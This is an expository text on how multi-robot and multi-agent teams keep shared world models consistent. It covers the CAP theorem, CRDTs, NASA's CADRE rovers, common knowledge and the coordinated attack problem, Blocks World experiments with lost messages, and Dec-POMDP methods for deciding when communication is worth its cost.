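If the team uses the majority protocol, robot 4 can't complete its entry, because it can reach only two replicas. The northern robots can still read and write the map, but the southern ones can't until the link returns. This protocol gives the team consistency, which here means that every completed read returns the latest completed write. If the team chooses availability instead, every robot that asks gets an answer, but robot 4 records the flood in its own copy and robot 1 reads "dry".

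No protocol can provide both consistency and availability during the split. Since no message gets through, robot 1 receives the same information whether or not robot 4 has recorded a flood. It can answer "dry" and risk being wrong, or it can refuse to answer. Computer scientists call this result the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Designers can't rule out rockfalls, so in practice they choose between consistency and availability, although they sometimes describe the theorem as a choice of any two of the three.

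The southern robots can still move if the team chooses consistency. Robot 4 has seen the flood and can avoid it, provided its program separates its own observations from what the team has agreed on. The team can also make different choices for different tasks. It might let both groups add to their maps, at the risk of surveying a tunnel twice, but require a majority before any robot sets out for the only charging station.

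The designers of NASA's CADRE mission, which will send three small rovers and a base station to the Moon, chose availability. Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* that the designers considered a shared world model, in which every rover plans for the entire team and carries out its own part. NASA had already used that approach on its Starling satellites, whose models are very likely to converge because radio links in orbit are fairly predictable. On the lunar surface, terrain and disturbed dust can disrupt the signal, and rovers planning from different models could interfere with each other in ways that are hard to diagnose.

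CADRE's rovers instead elect one leader, which plans for everyone. Every ten seconds, they send the leader the information it needs and can't work out itself, and send the same information to a "designated survivor" in case the leader fails. The database that handles this doesn't guarantee that the copies agree. A leader with old information may produce a bad plan, but all the rovers still work from the same plan. Each rover also checks each task against its own state and rejects the task if, for example, the rover lacks the power for it.

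The design still depends on contact with the leader. Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge that the rovers may act without coordination for a while if a message to abort a joint task arrives late. The evidence so far comes from tests on Earth, and in September 2026 *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) still described the mission as upcoming.

### Which information merges safely?

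When the link in the mine returns, the two groups have to combine their maps. Some kinds of information are harder to combine than others.

| Information | How to merge two copies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Roads or tunnels discovered | Take the union | A mistaken entry stays for good |
| Samples collected by the team | Keep a count for each robot and take the higher figure for each | Adding the copies' totals counts some samples twice |
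| An opponent's position | Keep the sighting with the latest time | A wrong clock can make an old sighting win |
| Roads that can close | Keep the latest report about each road | Taking the union brings closed roads back |
| Who has claimed a task | No merge satisfies both claimants | Both may already have started |

A set of discovered roads is easy to merge because it only grows. If the north has roads 1–2 and 2–3, and the south has 2–3 and 5–6, the merged map has all three roads. As with the explorers' lists, the robots can merge in any order and repeat the merge without changing the result. A vehicle that doesn't know whether its message arrived can therefore safely report a road again, although it couldn't safely repeat a request for a repairer.

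In *CC-OPI* (2026), a method for dividing tasks among drones with poor communication, each drone keeps a set of the tasks it knows to be finished, with a version number, and removes those tasks from its route. When a drone that has been out of contact learns that others have finished a task, it stops pursuing it. Each drone also calculates the time left until each task's deadline. This doesn't depend on the drone's location, so drones that know the same tasks and have accurate clocks agree on which are urgent without exchanging messages.

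When robots report different positions for an opponent, the usual rule is to keep the latest report, because taking the union would put the opponent in several places at once. This rule requires comparable times. If robot 4's clock is a minute fast, its sightings will override newer ones from robot 1. Designers can instead use a logical clock, a counter that each agent raises with every event and moves past any higher number it receives. An agent that has received a report and then corrects it always gives the correction a higher number. But the counter doesn't reliably show which sighting is newer when the robots haven't been in contact. If a busy robot's counter is at 90 and a quiet one's is at 12, the busy robot's sighting will override the other even if it is older.

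Averaging reports as they arrive can leave the robots' copies of the world model permanently different. Suppose three robots place an object at 0, 4 and 8 metres along a tunnel. A robot that averages the first two reports gets 2 metres, and averaging that with the third gives 5. A robot that receives the reports in the opposite order gets 6 and then 3. If each robot instead keeps all the labelled reports in a set that only grows, and calculates the average from that set, it uses more memory, but every robot that has received all three reports gets 4 metres.

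Computer scientists have already worked out many such rules and built them into data structures called conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. Each CRDT has a built-in way of merging, designed so that any two replicas that have received the same updates are in the same state, whatever order the updates came in. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) lists the grow-only set and the last-write-wins map as common examples. The first suits the roads, and the second suits the opponents' positions. An agent can change its own copy at once, without asking a leader or a majority.

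Replicas can send one another their entire state from time to time, or they can broadcast each update as it happens. *SafarDB* (2026) explains that the two methods are equivalent in theory, but that sending the state requires a more elaborate merge, while sending every update creates more traffic. Neither method guarantees how soon the replicas will agree, so agents that compute a joint plan from a CRDT can still collide before their replicas match.

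*A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms* (Fielding, Demazure and colleagues, 2026) tested a last-write-wins store on a simulated constellation of 66 satellites. The satellites shared a catalogue of objects in orbit, and each could communicate with up to four neighbours. When the ground station sent an update, the satellites passed it on in one of two ways.

| Method | Messages from the ground | Messages between satellites | Total |
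|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station contacts every satellite | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Each satellite forwards to all its other neighbours | 1 | 177 | 178 |
| Satellites forward along a tree of links | 1 | 65 | 66 |

Messages from the ground use the most resources, so both methods of forwarding helped. Sixty-five messages were enough to reach the remaining satellites, but forwarding to all neighbours sent another 112 to satellites that already had the update. This redundancy gives some protection, because an update can still get round a broken link. With a tree, one broken link cuts off every satellite beyond it until the satellites build a new tree. Fielding and colleagues found that when several updates spread at once, traffic grew more slowly than the number of updates, because satellites dropped versions older than the one they had.

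The experiment shows that such a store can run on few resources, but it did not test the difficult cases. All updates came from the ground, which numbered them in order, so no two satellites made competing changes. The links between satellites also stayed the same throughout.

Merging can't fully resolve competing claims. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue swarm in which each group of drones keeps a copy of a common task board as a CRDT, and each group that loses contact elects its own leader. Separated groups can keep working, but their leaders may assign the same search to different drones. The groups can merge their boards when they meet again, but by then the second drone has already made the flight. In other cases, a merge can't keep both claims. *S-Bus* (2026) gives the example of two language model agents that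 record different databases for the same project, one PostgreSQL and the other DynamoDB.

Even if a merge keeps every change, the result may not make sense. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), several coding agents edit the same files, and a CRDT merges their changes character by character. No text gets lost, but if two agents define the same function in incompatible ways, both definitions end up in the file and the program won't compile. Two agents that independently pick one of five files at random will choose the same one a fifth of the time. Cho and Lee therefore added a separate step in which an agent claims a file before writing to it, and a server refuses the claim if another agent already holds that file. That works while every agent can reach the server, but in the mine, only the robots on the server's side of the rockfall could have claimed anything.

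## Can separate agents know that their models agree, and what if messages are lost?

When the link in the mine returns, a good merging rule can make all the robots' maps identical, but it gives no robot a way to know that they are. Robot 4 may have sent its last entry without finding out whether robot 1 received it. This matters if they are about to do something that only works if both do it, such as lifting a fallen beam.

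### Equal models and common knowledge

Suppose robot 4 reports that tunnel 7 has flooded, and robot 1 receives the report and copies it into its own model. The two robots' entries for the tunnel are now equal. Robot 1 knows this because it has seen the report, but robot 4 doesn't. If robot 1 sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, both robots know that their entries are equal. Robot 1 still can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so it doesn't know that robot 4 knows. The equality would be common knowledge only if both robots knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on without end.

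These distinctions come from Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. In their main definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that looks the same to that agent. They also describe a much weaker state, distributed knowledge, in which the agents could work out a fact by pooling what they know. The three explorers had distributed knowledge of a route to place 6 before any of them had shared a road.

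Agents don't always need to know that their models are equal. In the joint computation with three goals, agents with equal data and equal code made matching plans whether or not any of them could confirm the match. An agent does need some assurance of the match if acting alone would be dangerous.

A puzzle about muddy children shows what the higher levels of knowledge add. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and neither ever can. But if he first announces that at least one child is muddy, both answer no the first time he asks and yes the second time. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time.

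Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy. Alice learned from the announcement that Bob knew it too. If the father had told each child separately, without the other noticing, it wouldn't have helped. A radio broadcast that some robots may miss is more like these private conversations than the public announcement, because the robots that hear it can't tell who else did.

### The coordinated attack

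According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised the best-known problem of this kind in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, that general loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

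General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so A won't attack without an acknowledgement. B sends one, and it also arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. B realises that A won't attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

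This suggests that the generals can't succeed, and Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no cleverer exchange of messages would help. Suppose the generals follow rules that guarantee they only ever attack together, and that one night they attack after exactly five messages have arrived.

1. Say that B sent the fifth message. No message arrived after it, so B received nothing that could reveal whether it got through.
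2. Now imagine a night that goes the same way, except that the messenger is captured with the fifth message and no later message arrives either. Everything looks the same to B, so B attacks.
3. The rules guarantee that B never attacks alone, so A must attack too. The generals therefore attack on a night when only four messages arrive.
4. The same argument applies to the fourth message, then to the third, the second and the first. In the end, the generals attack on a night when no message arrives.

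But on that night, B has never heard of an attack, and the generals started with no plan. This contradiction shows that no such rules exist. The argument holds for any number of messages, even on a night when they all arrive, because the generals have to allow for nights when messages are lost.

Halpern and Moses prove two more general results that together explain the failure. First, whenever the generals attack under rules that guarantee a joint attack, the attack must be common knowledge between them. Second, if messages can get lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages arriving. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many. The generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack eventually.

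The results don't rule out agreements made in advance. If the generals had agreed, before they parted, to attack at dawn, they would have needed no messenger. The rules of a locker-room agreement can be common knowledge in the same way, but players can't use an unreliable channel to make it common knowledge that they have all seen the event that triggers a new formation.

### Reliable messages can still leave doubt

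Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the agents are unsure how long it takes. In another example from Halpern and Moses, R2 sends D2 a message that both know will arrive either at once or after a fixed delay, say one second. R2 sends it at noon, without writing the time on it, and has to wait until one second past noon to be sure that D2 has it. If D2 received it at one second past noon, D2 can't rule out that R2 had only just sent it, in which case R2 wouldn't be sure of its arrival for another second. R2 therefore has to wait until two seconds past noon before it knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has the message. Each further "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge.

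Both agents would have common knowledge that the message had arrived if delivery always took exactly one second. A common clock would also work, provided R2 included the sending time in the message. One second after that time, both would know that the message had arrived, and both would know that the other could work this out. All members of a group must gain common knowledge at the same instant, which a common clock makes possible. Real clocks and networks are never exact, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical distributed systems can't gain common knowledge of anything new.

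### Does a common store escape the result?

Halpern and Moses mention one setting where the levels of knowledge are all equivalent. If processors share a memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, then anything one of them knows is common knowledge. This seems to apply to a team that keeps its world model in a shared data structure on one machine, but agents that run their own control loops don't usually meet the condition.

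Suppose agent 1 writes "lift now" in the store. Agent 2 will find the entry the next time it reads the store, but agent 1 doesn't know when that will be. The entry is like a message that can't get lost but has an uncertain delay. If the operating system can pause agent 2 for any length of time, the entry can't become common knowledge, because Halpern and Moses's result also covers messages with unlimited delay. If the pause has a limit, the agents are in the same position as R2 and D2. A lock doesn't help, because it makes the agents read one after another.

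Agents with a common store can avoid this result if they also work in fixed steps. Suppose the designers build in a rule that entries written during step 40 stay unchanged throughout step 41, and that every agent reads them during step 41 and acts only in step 42. Those entries are then common knowledge when step 42 begins. The programming contest was well suited to such a rule because the server numbered the steps and waited for the agents' actions. AiWXX's waiting rule was similar. But common knowledge is no longer guaranteed if an agent can crash or miss a deadline, as AiWXX's agents sometimes did.

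Messages could meet the same conditions if the agents had a common clock and every message arrived within a known time, so the result depends on guarantees about delivery and timing rather than on the medium. These guarantees are much easier to give on one machine, where writes to memory don't get lost and all the agents can read the same clock.

A shared store can also make common knowledge unnecessary. Only one agent can withdraw a given record from a Linda tuple space, so agents can claim tasks by withdrawing the records that represent them, without knowing what the others know.

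### Settling for less

Halpern and Moses explain that common knowledge is necessary only for a very strong kind of coordination, in which the agents must act at exactly the same time and never fail to do so. Most tasks don't require this, which is why computers can routinely coordinate over unreliable networks despite these results.

One acknowledgement is enough when the designers can make it harmless for one side to act alone. Robot 4 can take hold of its end of the beam, report this and wait. Robot 1 starts lifting only when it receives the report. If the report is lost, robot 4 holds the beam needlessly until it times out, but neither robot lifts alone.

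Agents can also aim to act within a short interval of one another instead of simultaneously. If every broadcast reaches all the robots within the same 50 milliseconds, they can act on it within 50 milliseconds of one another. Halpern and Moses call this state of knowledge ε-common knowledge, where ε is the length of the interval. It's weaker than common knowledge because, during the interval, some robots have received the broadcast and others haven't. It could be enough for robots that need to lift within a tenth of a second of each other, but it still requires every broadcast to arrive.

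If messages can get lost, the agents can accept a small risk. Suppose robot 1 sends "lift at noon" ten times and then lifts at noon whatever happens. If each copy has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the others, the chance that none arrives is 1 in 1,024. But losses often have a common cause, such as a rockfall that would stop all ten copies.

The robots can limit the risk even when they can't predict which messages will get lost. Robot 1 draws a secret number from 1 to 10 and includes it in its first message. The robots then take turns replying until a message fails to arrive or eleven have been sent. At noon, each robot lifts only if it knows that at least the secret number of messages arrived. Suppose six arrived. The robot that received the sixth message knows of six, while the robot that sent it knows of only five. They act differently only if the secret number is 6,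 a one in ten chance. If all eleven arrive, both know of at least ten, so both lift. As long as the losses don't depend on the secret number, the risk is never above 10 per cent. A range of 1 to 100 would reduce that limit to 1 per cent but take up to 101 messages.

### Repeating a summary

Robots that have to keep their models consistent all the time can't have a long exchange about every entry. Khoo (2003), in *Implementing Efficient Joint Beliefs on Multi-Robot Teams*, proposed that each robot regularly broadcast all its data that matter to the team. Every robot then combines the latest reports by the same rule. For instance, the team counts a blue object as found if at least one robot sees it. Khoo used this method, called HIVEMind, on real robots that searched a building for objects and worked together to trap a moving target.

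Khoo's definition of sharing allows for delay and loss. A team shares a value with lag ε and reliability p if, with probability at least p, every robot has a version less than ε old at any time. Khoo describes the resulting world models as synchronised, but two robots can hold different values while an update is in transit, and for longer if the update is lost.

The robots can detect this because each one records when it last heard from each teammate. If that time is too old, messages aren't getting through. Each robot also includes these times in its own broadcasts, where they act as acknowledgements. If robot 1 reads that robot 4 last heard from it at three seconds past noon, it knows that robot 4 has robot 1's data from about that time, but not whether robot 4 has anything newer.

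Robots that send messages only when something changes can't detect failed reception, because silence may mean either that nothing has changed or that the link has failed. Khoo uses this point to prove that any method that lets robots detect failed reception must send at least as many packets as regular broadcasting. The proof counts packets rather than bytes, so a very short "no news" packet would also work, but repeating the whole summary also makes up for earlier losses.

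The summary has to describe what has happened so far, not only the latest event. Suppose the robots must respond to an enemy at point A and then to one at point B. If a robot broadcasts "enemy at A" and later "enemy at B", a teammate that misses the first report may never learn about A. Making the later broadcast "enemies seen at A and B" would give the teammate the information it missed.

Khoo simulated how many broadcasts it takes for news from one robot to reach the whole team. When 90 per cent of messages arrived, larger teams needed slightly more broadcasts, but when only 10 per cent arrived, the news took a very long time to spread. The figures below show how many broadcasts are needed for a 99 per cent chance that every teammate has received at least one, if losses are independent.

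| Chance that a message arrives | Team of 10 | Team of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 3 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 17 |
| 10 per cent | 65 | 110 |

The quality of the link matters far more than the size of the team. At one broadcast a second, a team of ten would need about a minute on the worst link, and by then the news might be useless. Khoo acknowledges that on real wireless networks, one lost message is often followed by several more. Broadcasting more often therefore helps less than the table suggests.

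### Lost messages in Blocks World

Van den Oever (2020) tested how communication failure affects teams whose designers assumed that every message would arrive (*The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*, master's thesis, Delft University of Technology). In the simulation, agents search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver six of them, each a different colour, to a "dropzone" in a given order. Agents can see only their immediate surroundings, and only one agent fits in a room at a time. If an agent delivers the wrong colour, the block disappears.

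The experiment compared four teams. In the simplest, agents told one another only about deliveries. In the second, they also reported which rooms they had visited and where the blocks were. In the other two, they also negotiated who would fetch which block, so that they could collect later blocks in advance. In the "reactive" team, an agent asked for permission and waited until all its teammates had agreed. In the "proactive" team, an agent started at once and gave up the block if there was a conflict.

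Van den Oever ran each team with three, five and eight agents on six maps. The maps had one, two or three blocks of each colour, either concentrated in two rooms or spread out. The chance that an agent would not receive a message was 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 or 100 per cent. Van den Oever ran each combination about 40 times and counted a run as a failure if it had not finished after 110 seconds. The last column of the table gives results after a repair to the agents.

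| Team | Average time without loss | Finished with loss | Finished with loss after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | 52.0 seconds | 55 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Rooms and blocks | 46.3 seconds | 54 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Proactive negotiation | 29.9 seconds | 1.3 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Reactive negotiation | 29.3 seconds | 0.02 per cent | 0 per cent |

When no messages were lost, the negotiating teams were by far the fastest. When messages were lost, the proactive team finished only 56 of 4,231 runs and the reactive team 1 of 4,212. A reactive agent that doesn't receive a reply waits forever. In the proactive team, two agents can end up fetching the same block, leaving no one to fetch another. If that other block is next in the order, the whole team waits for it forever. Van den Oever suggests a time limit on negotiations, after which an agent would assume that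 the exchange had failed and try again.

The repair dealt with a different problem, which began when an agent missed the news of a delivery. That agent could bring a colour the team had already delivered and announce it as a new delivery. Its teammates could then skip a colour that was still needed and bring later colours too early. Blocks brought too early disappeared, so on maps with only one block of each colour, the team could no longer finish. Before putting a block down, the repaired agents checked in the dropzone how many blocks the team had delivered correctly. This corrected their beliefs without messages from teammates, but it did not fix failed negotiations. With message loss, the proactive team finished 55 runs and the reactive team finished none.

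After the repair, lost messages could no longer make the task impossible for the two simpler teams, but 38 per cent of their runs with message loss still ran out of time. An agent working alone always finished within 97 seconds. Van den Oever concludes that the agents obstructed one another, which is plausible because they had to queue for rooms. In runs with message loss, each additional agent lowered the odds of finishing by about 28 per cent across all four teams.

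### Why 5 per cent loss looked like 100

Surprisingly, the amount of loss made almost no difference. Across all four teams, 27.9 per cent of runs succeeded at 5 per cent loss and 28.1 per cent at 100 per cent loss. After the repair, the figures were 31.8 and 31.2 per cent. Van den Oever concludes that the presence of communication failure matters, but its probability doesn't.

A simple calculation makes this hard to believe. In the team that reported only deliveries, a group of three agents sends 12 messages, one to each of two teammates for each of six deliveries. If each message has a 95 per cent chance of arriving, all 12 arrive in 0.95¹² = 54 per cent of runs. The same calculation gives 29 per cent for five agents and 12 per cent for eight, so nearly a third of this team's runs at 5 per cent loss should have lost no messages. Those runs should have been as fast as the runs at zero loss,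 half of which took less than 51 seconds. But the fastest of the 396 successful runs at 5 per cent loss took 52.5 seconds.

The program therefore almost certainly dropped far more than 5 per cent of messages, or the loss setting slowed the agents in some other way. According to the thesis, the agents' own code dropped each message with a fixed probability, but the thesis doesn't include that code. If a bug made the agents drop every message whenever the setting was above zero, that would explain why all six levels of loss gave nearly the same results. In a smaller pilot study, van den Oever used a modified version of the agents' programming language to drop messages. One pilot team, which negotiated but checked the state of the task for itself, became gradually less successful as the loss increased.

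The comparison between no loss and total loss doesn't depend on how the program handled intermediate levels of loss. It shows that negotiation can make a team much faster, yet the team can still do worse than a single agent when its messages stop arriving. The experiment can't show how much loss a negotiating team could tolerate, and it provides no good evidence that losing one message in twenty is as harmful as losing them all.

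## What should an agent send, and when is it worth the cost?

Van den Oever's agents sent a report whenever an event on their designers' list occurred, whether or not a teammate could use the information. An agent can instead estimate each message's value to the team and send it only if that value exceeds the cost of sending it.

Suppose agent A discovers that a bridge is closed, and its partner B doesn't know. A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B will go to the bridge, where B would lose 20 steps. Telling B therefore saves the team 0.3 × 20 = 6 steps on average. Sending a message can also use airtime, battery power and the time B spends reading. A should send the message if this is equivalent to losing 1 step, but stay silent if it is equivalent to losing 8, even though B will sometimes lose 20 steps as a result.

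The message is valuable only because it changes what B does. If B would notice the closure from a distance and lose only 5 steps, the message is worth 1.5 steps. If B already knows about the closure, the message is worth nothing. A report that the bridge is open is also worth nothing if B would have assumed so. If half of all messages get lost, telling B is worth 3 steps instead of 6.

B could also ask whether the bridge is closed. Suppose B is on its way there and thinks the chance of closure is 0.05. Asking would save B 0.05 × 20 = 1 step on average, and it takes two messages. Telling is worth more here because A already knows that the bridge is closed.

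These calculations cover only the next decision. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, calls the result the "myopic" value of information. B might need the bridge tomorrow, so a message that is worth nothing now could be useful later. A full calculation has to cover everything that might happen afterwards, including later messages.

### The team as one decision problem

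Researchers often set up this calculation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has the following parts.

| Part | In the bridge example |
|---|---|
| States of the world | Where A and B are, and whether the bridge is open |
| Actions for each agent | Move along a road, or wait |
| The probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions | A move usually succeeds, and the bridge may close |
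| The probability of each observation | An agent near the bridge can usually see whether it is open |
| One reward for the whole team | Minus 1 for each step before an agent reaches its destination |
| A number of steps | 100 |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. "Partially observable" means that an agent's observations may not be enough to identify the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations an agent might make. The task is to find a policy for each agent so that together they maximise the team's expected total reward.

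Even tiny problems have a huge number of policies. Suppose that at each step, two agents each make one of two possible observations and then choose between two actions. Over three steps, each agent has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible observation histories and therefore 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies, which gives the pair about 268 million combinations. Over five steps, the pair has about 2 × 10³⁷ combinations.

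Planning is difficult both because there are many policies and because the agents' policies depend on each other. When A has seen that the bridge is closed, it doesn't know what B has seen, so A's best action depends on what B would do after each of B's possible histories. B's best action depends on A's policy in the same way. A designer therefore can't choose the best action for one history without considering the others.

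If the agents share every observation instantly and at no cost, they always have the same history, so the team is in effect a single decision-maker with everyone's sensors and actions. The three-step example has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible joint histories and four joint actions. The designer can find the best joint action for each history separately, starting with the last step and working backwards, which takes only 84 × 4 = 336 evaluations.

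Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Multiagent Teamwork*, extend the Dec-POMDP with messages that can have a cost. They prove that when messages are free, no rule for sending them can beat sharing every observation, because a team that hears everything can work out what a team that hears less would have heard and act only on that.

They also show how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given total reward in a given number of steps. Each entry in the table is a complexity class, and the problem is as hard as any in that class.

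| Messages | Each agent can identify the state alone | The agents can identify the state by pooling their observations | The state can remain uncertain even after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Allowed, at any cost | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE |

For problems in P, the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in PSPACE, the same limit applies to memory, but the time may grow much faster. NEXP includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, and no algorithm can solve the hardest of them in the time allowed for P.

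The problem in the middle row is as hard as the one in the first because it includes cases where messages cost too much to be useful. A particular team may still benefit from costly messages. All the entries describe the difficulty of solving the worst case exactly, so a real team's problem may be much easier.

Sharing through a data structure on one computer is almost free and instant, so a team like Python-DTU belongs near the bottom row. But even a problem in P can be too large to solve exactly, because its size includes the number of states. There are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to place 28 vehicles on a map of 500 vertices. This is one more reason for agents with identical models to use an approximate method such as an auction.

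### Mutual belief at any price

Pynadath and Tambe used their model to criticise joint intentions theory, Cohen and Levesque's influential account of teamwork. According to this theory, an agent that privately concludes that the team's goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must make this a mutual belief of the whole team. Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that it may be false. Lost messages can make it unattainable, but Pynadath and Tambe object to the rule even when every message arrives immediately. The theory does not account for the cost of communication, and in their view mutual belief is valuable only if it improves what the team does.

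Pynadath and Tambe's test case has two helicopters, a transport and an escort, crossing enemy territory. The escort can destroy a radar unit somewhere on the route. Until the transport knows that the radar is gone, it has to fly low and slowly. The escort must decide whether to report the radar's destruction, which the transport may also see for itself. Pynadath and Tambe varied the cost of the message and how easily the transport could see the event, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 121 combinations.

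They compared three simple rules with an exact calculation that the escort makes when it destroys the radar. Under the first rule, the escort always reports, as in Jennings' implementation of joint intentions theory. Under the second, it never reports. The third rule comes from STEAM, an earlier system of Tambe's, and sends a message if τ × Cmt > Cc, where τ is the probability that the agents will fail to coordinate without the message, Cmt is the cost of that failure, and Cc is the cost of the message. For the bridge, τ is 0.3, Cmt is 20, and Cc is 1 or 8.

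| Rule | Average loss compared with the exact calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM | 0.063 | 0.587 |

Always reporting did worst when sending a message carried a high penalty and the transport would probably have seen the event anyway, while silence did worst when the penalty was low and the transport would probably have missed the event. The two policies' averages are almost equal, but this depends on the range of conditions that Pynadath and Tambe chose. A team whose messages carry almost no penalty should always report.

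STEAM did better because it switches between always reporting and never reporting according to the conditions. But for any given combination of conditions, it makes the same choice every time. The exact calculation also depends on where the transport might be, so even a high-cost message is worth sending if the transport still has a long way to fly.

The bridge example shows how much this flexibility can save. Suppose that B starts near the bridge one day in three and has a 0.9 chance of going there on those days, but never goes there on other days. The average chance is 0.3, as before, and a message takes 8 steps. The team loses an average of 6 steps a day if A never tells B, and 8 if A always does. If A sends the message only when B starts nearby, the team loses about 2.7 steps a day on average. A must know where B starts to do this, so information about a teammate can make later messages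 more selective.

In many of the helicopter settings, the exact calculation sometimes favoured silence even though the transport might not have seen the radar destroyed, because mutual belief was not worth the communication needed to establish it. The calculation is still imperfect because it considers only whether to report at the moment of destruction. When the transport is likely to see the event, the escort does best to wait one step and report only if the transport is still flying low. Considering such delays improved the result by only 0.011 on average, and finding the best policy took more than 150 minutes of computing, compared with at most 5 seconds for the simpler calculation.

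### Deciding during the mission

Designers can also plan as if messages were free and let the agents decide at run time whether to send each one. Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005) proposed such a method in *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*. The joint plan is easier to compute because it treats the team as one decision-maker, but the agents then need a way to follow it without constantly sharing their observations.

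Each agent keeps a list of every joint belief the team might hold, with probabilities, and uses it to choose the joint action. It leaves its own observations out of the list until it has shared them, so all the agents have the same list and choose the same joint action. An agent sends its observations only if adding them to the list would change the joint action and improve the expected result by more than the message costs.

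Suppose two robots are carrying a beam and have to take the same route. Crossing the bridge takes 10 steps if it is open and 30 if it is closed, while a ford always takes 16. Both robots initially believe the bridge is open with probability 0.8. The bridge takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 steps on average, so they head for it. Robot 1 now sees that it is closed. If robot 1 reports this, both will use the ford and take 16 steps instead of 30, so the message is worth 14 steps. If robot 1 had seen an open bridge, the message would have been worthless because the plan would have stayed the same.

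Until robot 1 sends the message, it has to keep heading for a bridge that it knows is closed, because if it turned towards the ford alone, the robots would drop the beam. The method guarantees that the agents act together, but their decisions are worse as a result.

Robot 2 might also learn from silence. If it knows that robot 1 would have reported a closed bridge, the lack of a message suggests that the bridge is open or that robot 1 hasn't seen it yet. Roth leaves interpreting silence to future work.

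The list of possible beliefs can grow very quickly. If two robots each make one of two observations per step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations after six steps. Roth acknowledges that the methods required too much computation for real-world problems at the time.

### Choosing what goes into a message

Roth's interest in the problem came from CMPack'02, a team that played football with Sony's four-legged AIBO robots. At first, each robot broadcast its entire world model with every update, up to 20 times a second. The messages took half a second to arrive on average, and sometimes as long as five seconds. They also overloaded the robots, which slowed down and occasionally crashed.

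The team then gave each robot two world models, one individual and one shared. Robots broadcast their positions twice a second and reported the ball only if they had seen it since their last message. They trusted their own observations over their teammates' reports. CMPack'02 won its league's world championship in 2002, and Roth says the new strategy helped.

When an agent can send only a few messages, the report that most reduces its teammate's uncertainty isn't always the most valuable. Suppose A has mapped twenty unknown roads that B will never use, and has also seen that the bridge B plans to cross is closed. The road map removes far more uncertainty, but only the report about the bridge changes B's route.

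*What to Communicate?* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2006) presents a method for choosing which observations to send. The agent first works out which joint action the team would choose if the agent shared its whole history, and which the team would choose if the agent shared nothing. It then adds observations to the message one at a time, each time picking the one that most favours the first action over the second. Roth notes that this greedy approach has limitations. For instance, it can miss two observations that are useful only in combination, because it judges each one separately.

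An agent can also send the action it thinks best instead of its observations. If robot 1 suggests the ford, robot 2 can infer that robot 1 thinks the bridge has less than a 0.7 chance of being open, because at 0.7 both routes take 16 steps on average. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) uses this kind of inference to rule out beliefs a teammate can't hold. On standard test problems, teams did about as well as fully centralised ones when the suggestions ruled out enough beliefs. A suggestion to take the bridge would be less useful to robot 2, since it fits every probability from 0.7 to 1.

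### Beliefs or goals?

Several experiments have compared messages about the world with messages about what an agent is going to do. *The Role of Communication in Coordination Protocols for Cooperative Robot Teams* (Wei, Hindriks and Jonker, 2014) used the Blocks World for Teams simulation. Van den Oever later used the same simulation to study lost messages, but in Wei and colleagues' experiments every message arrived. Teams of 5 or 10 robots searched 12 or 24 rooms and had to deliver 10 of the 30 blocks. In one task, all the blocks were the same colour. In the other, the robots had to deliver various colours in a given order. Wei and colleagues ran each setting 50 times.

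Robots that shared beliefs reported which blocks they had found, what they were holding and where they were. Robots that shared goals reported which block they wanted to hold and where they wanted to go. Other teams shared both or nothing. The silent robots followed a sensible strategy in which they started with a random room, then went to the nearest unvisited one, putting off any room where they found a teammate.

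When five robots searched 12 rooms, sharing beliefs cut the time by 34.15 per cent for blocks of one colour and by 44.5 per cent for blocks in a given order.

| What five robots shared | Average time | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.26 seconds | 0 |
| Goals | 22.23 seconds | 288 |
| Beliefs | 15.13 seconds | 318 |

Sending beliefs saved about 0.04 seconds per message, more than twice as much as sending goals. The order makes communication more valuable because a robot can waste a trip by fetching a colour that the team no longer needs. When all the blocks are the same colour, almost any block will do until the team has finished.

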